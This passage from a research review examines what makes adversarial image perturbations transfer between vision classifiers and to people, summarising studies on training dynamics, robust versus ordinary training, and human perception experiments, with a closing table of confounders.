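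This mechanism does not require the networks to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and BenShmuel expects it to work even on random noise. It therefore suggests that shared image statistics matter more than features that predict the label. However, he measured angles, not transfer rates. He also counted an angle of 140 degrees as 40, so opposite directions would appear closely aligned, even though a step that raises one network's loss would then lower the other's. This could happen here because the average image can enter two networks' gradients with opposite signs.

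In a longer experiment, BenShmuel trained networks to tell aeroplanes from cars with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0001. Both settings gave about the same final accuracy, but the angles between the networks' adversarial directions were very different. The data and architecture were the same, so the training procedure must affect how closely these directions align. He suspects that strong early alignment leads the networks towards similar solutions. The learning rate could also act differently, for example by changing how smooth the loss is.

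Earlier researchers had noticed that adversarial examples transfer better from partly trained source models than from fully trained ones, and suggested that networks learn robust features first and non-robust features later. *Going Further* (2023) tested this by training sources on Ilyas and colleagues' robust and non-robust datasets. Transfer from sources trained on either dataset, or on ordinary images, peaked around epochs 50 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set) and then declined. Stopping early also improved transfer to target models trained on either dataset. A switch from robust to non-robust features therefore cannot easily explain the decline.

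### The training objective

Two networks with the same architecture and the same photographs can still be trained on different objectives, and Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between supervised and contrastive networks. Adversarial training is closer to standard supervised training, because the network still learns to classify labelled images but must also resist perturbations.

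*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares four ordinary ImageNet classifiers with four adversarially trained ones. Each group contains a ResNet-50, a ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network), a ViT and a Swin. For each image and classifier, the researchers made a map that marks every colour value as +1 if the loss gradient there was clearly positive, −1 if it was clearly negative and 0 if it was close to zero. They measured the similarity between two classifiers as the cosine between their maps. For example, if two maps each have 40 nonzero values out of 100, and 20 of these are in the same positions, 18 with the same sign and 2 with opposite signs, the similarity is (18 − 2)/40 = 0.4.

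Only pairs of robust classifiers were clearly similar on this measure. The other pairs scored near zero but may still be slightly similar, because with so many colour values even a cosine of 0.01 can be well above chance.

Transfer followed a similar pattern at a budget of 4/255. Projected gradient descent on one robust classifier fooled another 5.8% of the time on average, and an attack on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other ordinary classifiers 2.8% of the time. Even direct attacks fooled the robust classifiers only 14.2% to 42.0% of the time. The highest transfer rate between two robust classifiers was 13.6%, from Swin to ViT, which was about a third of the success rate of a direct attack on ViT. Both models came from the same earlier study of how to train robust transformers, so a shared training recipe may have contributed.

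The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture but were trained with different objectives. Only 0.4% of adversarial examples made on the ordinary version fooled the robust one, and 5.6% transferred in the other direction. A shared architecture is evidently not enough for examples to transfer well when the objectives differ.

At a budget of 16/255, however, perturbations from the robust Swin fooled the ordinary classifiers 68.0% to 95.6% of the time, even though the similarity between robust and ordinary classifiers was near zero. The paper warns that large perturbations can damage an image for any classifier. But under the same size limit, perturbations from the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other three ordinary classifiers only 3.0% to 8.8% of the time, so size alone cannot explain the difference. Gradients at the clean image may be a poor guide to the effect of a large perturbation, as the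 research on smoothness would predict.

*Defense That Attacks* reports the same advantage for robust sources across a wider range of networks. Its main experiment pairs four small source architectures with eight larger targets, each in an ordinary and a robust version, at a budget of 16/255. Robust targets kept 13.16% accuracy under attacks from robust sources and 48.09% under attacks from ordinary ones. Ordinary targets kept 26.58% and 32.88%, respectively. Attacks from robust sources also transferred better between convolutional networks and transformers.

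These robust targets had little resistance to perturbations this large. They had been trained on perturbations of only 2/255, and direct attacks of 5/255 already reduced every robust network in the collection to below 13% accuracy. The researchers also trained all the robust networks themselves but downloaded the ordinary ones, so pairs of robust networks shared more of their training procedure than just the use of adversarial examples.

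### Human observers

People do not learn to see from ImageNet, and their brains do not use any of the architectures in these experiments. So if perturbations made for networks also influence people, some of what transfers must come from images in general rather than a particular dataset or architecture. In an early result, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) found that perturbations biased people towards the attacker's chosen class when they had little time to look.

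Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed participants two versions of the same photograph and asked which looked more like a given class, such as a cat. In one experiment, one version carried a perturbation made by attacking several networks to push the image towards "cat", and the other carried the same perturbation flipped left to right. Flipping keeps the perturbation's size and texture but breaks its match with the picture, a control that the histogram study lacked. Participants chose the "cat" version slightly more often than chance.

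In another experiment, participants saw two versions of an image, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some trials they were asked which looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Their answers shifted with the question, so they were not just picking the more distorted image.

The effect on people was reliable but tiny. When each pixel could change by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255, people chose in line with the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the attack had not used, where chance is 50%. Lapses of attention would weaken the human result a little, but most of the effect on the network must depend on something that networks share with each other and hardly share with people, such as their training images or their objective.

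Veerabadran and colleagues also compared a convolutional network with one that uses self-attention, the mechanism behind transformers. Both had trained on the same data and had almost the same accuracy. Perturbations from each network swayed people, with no clear difference when the researchers tested them separately (51.5% and 52.5%). When participants chose directly between the two kinds, they preferred the self-attention network's images, whose perturbations followed edges more closely. The researchers attribute the overlap between people and networks mainly to subtle statistics of natural images, because such different architectures both produced it.

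Other studies disagree about how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can often anticipate the label a machine will give, even to images that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replied that the agreement was weak and varied a lot, and that people were partly guessing from superficial features such as colour. When its experiments controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance. Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments flipped the perturbations and varied the questions, which answers part of this criticism, but only for a small bias in a forced choice.

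Some perturbations may appear to transfer to people because they change what the picture shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people often misclassify perturbed CIFAR-10 images that fool the strongest robust networks. Such images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, and counting them inflates the transfer rate between networks.

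Robust training makes networks rely less on fragile features, but it does not necessarily bring them closer to people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched an image generator for pictures that one robust classifier confidently placed in one class and another robust classifier in a different class. They collected 1,008 such images and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. The four classifiers matched individual answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time.

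The classifiers average 50% by design because every answer agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers in a pair, but none of the four matched human answers notably better than the others. Seventeen other robust classifiers give a fairer comparison because the researchers had not used them to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time and with one another 67.2%, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3%. Robust classifiers can therefore be sensitive to similar parts of a photograph and still disagree about images farther from their training data.

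### The manipulations compared

The table lists the main manipulations, their effects and the confounders that limit what each can show.

| Ingredient | Manipulation | Effect | Main confounders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of model | VGG-16 examples shown to histogram classifiers (Hsain and colleagues) | Relative accuracy drops of 16.6% to 59.1% | No random-noise control; attacks on training images |
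| Architecture | Same or different design of deepfake detector (*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*) | 13.5 to 22.3 points more transfer | Shared pretrained weights; one training run each |
| Training data | Same or different training set, same study | 3.2 to 19.0 points more transfer | Effect depends on the attack; common collection of faces |
| Individual images | Overlap from none to all (Richards and colleagues) | No consistent rise with overlap | Both halves come from one dataset |
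| Course of training | Angle measured after each step (BenShmuel) | From about 90 to under 40 degrees in one step | Opposite directions count as aligned; no transfer rates |
| Objective | Ordinary or adversarial training (*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*) | Clear similarity only between robust classifiers | Some shared recipes; pattern changes with a larger budget |
| Human or network | Same perturbations shown to both (Veerabadran and colleagues) | 52% and 85.3% of choices follow the perturbation | Inattention; people and networks differ in many ways |
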